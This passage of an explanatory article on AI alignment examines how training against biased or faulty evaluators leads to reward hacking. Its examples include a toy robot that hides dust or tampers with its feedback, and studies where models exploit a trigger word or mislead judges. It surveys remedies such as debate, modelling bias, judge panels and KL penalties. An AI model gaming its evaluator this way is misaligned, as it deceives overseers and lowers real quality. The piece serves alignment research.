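The variance can't be negative, so the bias makes the model worse only if it favours bad answers strongly enough to outweigh the variance. This is impossible if b has a smaller standard deviation than R. Training can therefore still improve the model, at least at first, if the bias is mild and the answers differ widely in quality.

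The house robot shows how the improvement can end. Suppose it uses decoupled feedback, so tampering earns 0, while its owner scores cleaning at 1 and hidden dust at 1.2. If it starts with equal probabilities, the ideal result of training is:

| Optimisation strength w | Cleans | Hides dust | Tampers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 38% | 57% | 5% | 0.49 |
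| 10 | 12% | 88% | Almost never | 0.30 |
| No limit | Never | Always | Never | 0.20 |

The robot improves while it learns not to tamper, then gets worse as hiding dust replaces cleaning.

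## What could restore a guarantee when evaluators are biased?

An evaluator's answers alone can't show whether the evaluator is biased, because an unbiased evaluator with different values could give the same answers. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption from outside the feedback. Proposed remedies rely on different assumptions about how rare the evaluator's mistakes are, who can recognise them, or how far training can exploit them.

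### Assuming that mistakes are rare

*Debate* is a proposed way for people to judge claims too complex for them to check alone. Two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. In theory, the full argument is a large tree of smaller questions, some of which only a person can answer. Asking all of them would take too long, so the debaters narrow their disagreement down to a few. Asking a question repeatedly corrects for random error in the person's answers. But the argument must not depend on questions the person gets wrong every time, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows which ones they are.

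A 2025 proposal changes the rules of debate to allow for such mistakes. It treats the person as an *oracle*, a function that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly with some randomness. The oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, in unknown places. The debate then works as follows:

1. One AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true. Another, Bob, tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from an agreed distribution, μ.
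3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
4. Alice wins only if the claim survives these replacements.

Suppose a claim is false but the person's mistakes make it look true. The mistakes cover at most a fraction ε of questions, so Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers. Alice then loses, just as if the person had made no mistakes. In the house-robot example, Alice might cite the owner's opinion that the floor looks clean as evidence that the robot cleaned it. Bob can overwrite that opinion, so Alice needs other evidence, such as a full dust bag.

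Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so some true claims lose. With a thousand equally likely questions and ε = 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers, and a claim that depends on any one of them fails. Alice can still win with 21 questions that each bear on the claim, if the person answers them all correctly and the majority decides. If the person might already be wrong about ten, Alice needs 41. This resembles the majority vote in Theorem 19, but the votes come from different questions instead of different places.

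There may not be enough such questions for a narrow claim. Suppose the claim is that a particular computer program eventually stops, and μ gives equal weight to questions about every possible program. The questions relevant to this program might have a total weight of at most ε, in which case Bob could overwrite every answer that could help Alice.

Bob's rule may also be too large to write down. One solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask the copy whether to mark each question, resetting it every time. A random sample of questions from μ would show whether the copy marks too many. But the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate.

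### Which questions count?

A poor choice of μ can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose 1% of the questions people ordinarily face concern hidden dust, and the owner is wrong about all of them. Trained debaters ask different questions, and may steer towards ones where the owner's answers favour them, so that hidden dust comes up in 60% of the questions they ask.

If μ describes ordinary questions, the assumption holds at ε = 1%. But Bob can then overwrite 60% of the answers in the debate, and Alice will rarely win even with a true claim. If μ describes the questions the debaters ask, the assumption holds only if ε is at least 60%, which again lets Bob overwrite 60% of the answers. Setting ε at 1% for those questions would let Alice prove more, but Bob could no longer correct most of the owner's mistakes.

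Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this concentration. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that training on human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Measuring ε is also hard because it requires true answers to compare with the person's. Developers could compare quick judgements with those of expert teams who have more time, but this would miss any mistakes the experts share. They could instead raise ε until the debate stops producing useful results and then lower it slightly. That would give roughly the largest ε at which the debate is still useful, which may be too small to cover the evaluator's mistakes.

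### Adding some correct feedback

Developers could use a perfect verifier for some training steps if it is too expensive to use for all of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating between a perfect verifier and a faulty one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps largely fixed the plateaus, leaving only a delay in training. With the same schedule, accuracy still collapsed when the faulty verifier rewarded the word "python", though slightly more slowly. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the perfect verifier every second step.

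This fits the earlier finding that honest problem-solving prevails once it is rewarded more often than exploiting the verifier. Averaged over both verifiers, a wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.9 if one step in ten uses the perfect verifier but only 0.5 if every second step does, so honest attempts can start earning more than the exploit much sooner in the second case.

In most runs, the models kept using the trigger even when their accuracy recovered. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which earned the full reward from both verifiers. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer equally, so the models learned only from the perfect verifier.

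A biased person may keep making errors in the same direction. The robot's owner scores hidden dust higher than cleaning, no matter how often the robot hides it. If a share f of the feedback comes from someone who looks under the rug, hiding dust scores 1.2 − f on average, so cleaning scores higher only if f is above 20%. In general, the share of correct feedback must exceed 1 − g/b, where g is the true gap between the two options and b is the bias. If the owner overrated hidden dust by 4 instead of 1, more than 80% of the feedback would have to be correct.

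Developers may not need as much correct feedback if they choose well where to use it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained on their own most common answers. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

Correct labels can also improve the evaluator. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short texts that fooled a language-model judge and retrained the judge to reject them. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that wrongly accepted answers had caused. A new search still found texts that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

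All these methods need a source of correct answers, and developers often rely on human judgement because they don't have one. These methods are most promising where someone can find out the truth with extra effort, as the owner can by lifting the rug.

### Modelling the bias

Another approach is to give less weight to choices that look biased. In the standard choice model, β measures how consistently a person picks the better option, and one value usually covers every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, calculate a separate value for each:

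β = σ(k(θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises above θ. Choices that look biased get a β close to 0 and have little effect on the reward model.

Lowering β for a whole question can't correct a mistake that most people make, so Horter and colleagues make D depend on which answer the person chose. In the Linda problem, one of their examples, people read about a politically active woman called Linda. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Their choices would get a low β, while correct choices would keep a high one.

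This lets a minority outweigh the majority. If three people choose the wrong answer for every one who chooses the right one, the fitted reward model still ranks the right answer higher as long as β is more than three times as large for right choices as for wrong ones.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice problems designed to elicit 29 known biases. Simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. After training with the method, Mistral-7B, a small open language model, answered 67.6% of new problems correctly, up from 42.4%. When trained with a fixed β instead, it answered 1.7% correctly. Even when five out of six choices were biased, the model trained with the method answered 53.5% correctly.

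The result depended on how well the language model that estimated D recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it did little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point.

Horter and colleagues also used some true answers. The judging model had some biases backwards, so they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse these cases. They also chose k and θ with labelled data. The method is therefore consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, because it adds assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

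Those assumptions are fairly safe for textbook biases because psychologists agree on the right answers. They are less safe when an owner approves of hidden dust, because the owner may have been fooled or may not mind the dust. A language model that discounted the approval could be overriding a real preference, a risk of paternalism that Horter and colleagues acknowledge. A language model could also share the owner's blind spot and give the mistaken approval full weight.

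### Adding evaluators

Adding evaluators helps if most of them are right and their mistakes are independent. Developers increasingly use panels of language models, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. 100 people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the most common label counted as correct.

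Kohli then calculated the panel's effective votes using the same correlation adjustment that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to human raters. Effective votes are the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's votes. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had only 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

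The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy, since 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

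Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, because errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than across companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when the weights used the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a different method, which models the shared causes of judges' errors, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Nobody had tested either approach as a reward in reinforcement learning.

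People may be a better source of independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset. But the correct answer was defined as the most common human label, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much bias people share.

The same problem arises when people combine evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider AI agents that write many research papers on a new model. If ten papers each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all relied on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory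 way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

### Helping the evaluator

Developers can try to help evaluators make fewer mistakes, instead of correcting for the mistakes afterwards. This restores a guarantee only if the help makes evaluators' final judgements accurate. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone.

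In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and people did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

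This strategy can beat both the person and the model without any real oversight. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 70% of the rest right, together they get 82%. But the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer. As models improve, people would most need to check them on those questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with older OpenAI models. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people with its help were right 69% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

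The main experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and a chance to check the facts. Each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first opinion, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

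The guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time. Part of the problem was the quality of the guidance, since on questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation, which Recchia and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. An evaluator who did this during training would reward wrong answers that are hard to disprove.

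Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple kinds of help, with people judging subjects outside their expertise. Longer debates or expert judges might do better. Still, the results show that a new method should have to beat simply trusting the model.

### Help for evaluators with known flaws

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* uses simulated evaluators with deliberately chosen flaws to test which flaws such help can fix. In the task, which comes from the party game Codenames, a language model gives a one-word clue, and a program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses before the bad one.

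The evaluator estimates this score by comparing words. A lazy evaluator skips two of the six good words, and a negligent one skips two of the four bad words. A biased evaluator considers every word but halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words. The study compares two kinds of help. In the first, the model lists the good words it is aiming for, so the evaluator doesn't have to find them. In the second, the model still lists those words, and another model criticises the clue by naming bad words that the program would guess before one of the listed words.

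The list fully compensated for laziness, and the criticism also compensated for negligence, but neither corrected the bias. When a critic named a bad word, the biased evaluator still underestimated the word's similarity to the clue and could wrongly reject the criticism.

In some runs, the model also earned extra reward for misleading the evaluator. The table shows the average true score after training:

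| Help for the evaluator | Sound evaluator | Biased evaluator | Biased evaluator, with extra reward for misleading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| List of intended words | 3.11 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| List and criticism | 2.95 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Help seems to limit the damage from bias in the last column, but perhaps only because the language model had trouble finding the evaluator's mistakes. When a program that picked the highest-scoring clue from a random sample replaced the model, true scores fell to between 1.13 and 1.16 with or without help.

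Help can therefore fix errors that come from overlooking something, but not errors in judging what the evaluator sees. Many methods divide a hard question into easier ones, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these to still require judgement. Dividing the question still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but how often they do so for difficult research is an open question.

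### Limiting how far training goes

Developers can also leave the evaluator's mistakes alone and limit how strongly training exploits them. The usual method is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which most developers measure with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum is over all possible outputs y, where π(y) is the probability of y under the trained model and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. Training maximises the average observed reward minus D/w, so a larger w means stronger optimisation.

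If the bias varies by at most B from one output to another, a small D does provide a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the average bias can rise by at most B√(D/2), so any further increase in observed reward must come from true reward. When the house robot with decoupled feedback trains at w = 2, its observed reward rises by 0.33 and D is 0.26, so the bias could account for up to 0.36. That is slightly more than the observed rise, so the bound doesn't guarantee that true reward rose, although it did, by 0.09.

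The penalty doesn't correct the evaluator's ranking. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the starting policy, the observed reward alone determines which becomes more common. That is why the house robot mostly hid dust at w = 10. A better starting policy would help, because a robot that almost never hid dust would need much stronger optimisation to do so often. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also concludes that such a penalty needs a good enough starting policy or reward to get close to the best true reward.

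### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then have arbitrarily high observed reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence but no more true reward than the starting model.

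The proof makes a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more common. Suppose the starting model produces an error larger than t with probability e^(−√t). Raising that probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average observed reward. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is approximately the new probability times the logarithm of how much it grew. This is 0.01 for t = 1 million and 0.001 for t = 100 million, so the same gain in reward requires less divergence when the errors are larger. With a light-tailed probability such as e^(−t), the divergence would stay near 10.

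The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. Developers can prevent this failure by restricting rewards to a fixed range, as a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 does. But a fixed range can distort some tasks. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

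The penalty can fail even with light-tailed errors if those errors depend on true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to unlimited true reward if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit. In their example without independence, true reward follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive accurate scores. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. But a score of 10 requires either a true reward ten standard deviations above the mean or an error of about five standard deviations, and the error is far more likely. Selecting for higher and higher scores therefore yields mediocre outputs, whose average true reward approaches 0.

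Reward models may fail in practice because their errors depend on output quality. Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier work, strong optimisation against small reward models eventually reduced quality. Their theorem rules this out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so they suspect that the errors depended on quality.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for heavy tails based on *Rényi divergence*. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the trained model's outputs. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so one very large ratio can dominate it. In the example with t = 1 million, the KL divergence is 0.01 but the Rényi divergence is about 977. Quantilisation is stricter than either penalty because it limits the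 ratio for every output.

They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the observed reward can rise, as long as the tails aren't too heavy. The result covers the tail in the example but not tails that shrink only as a power of t. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept observed rewards closer to a more trusted score than a KL penalty did. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves. The owner's bias about hidden dust is never larger than 1, so it has no heavy tail, but a robot under a weak Rényi or KL penalty would still mostly hide dust.
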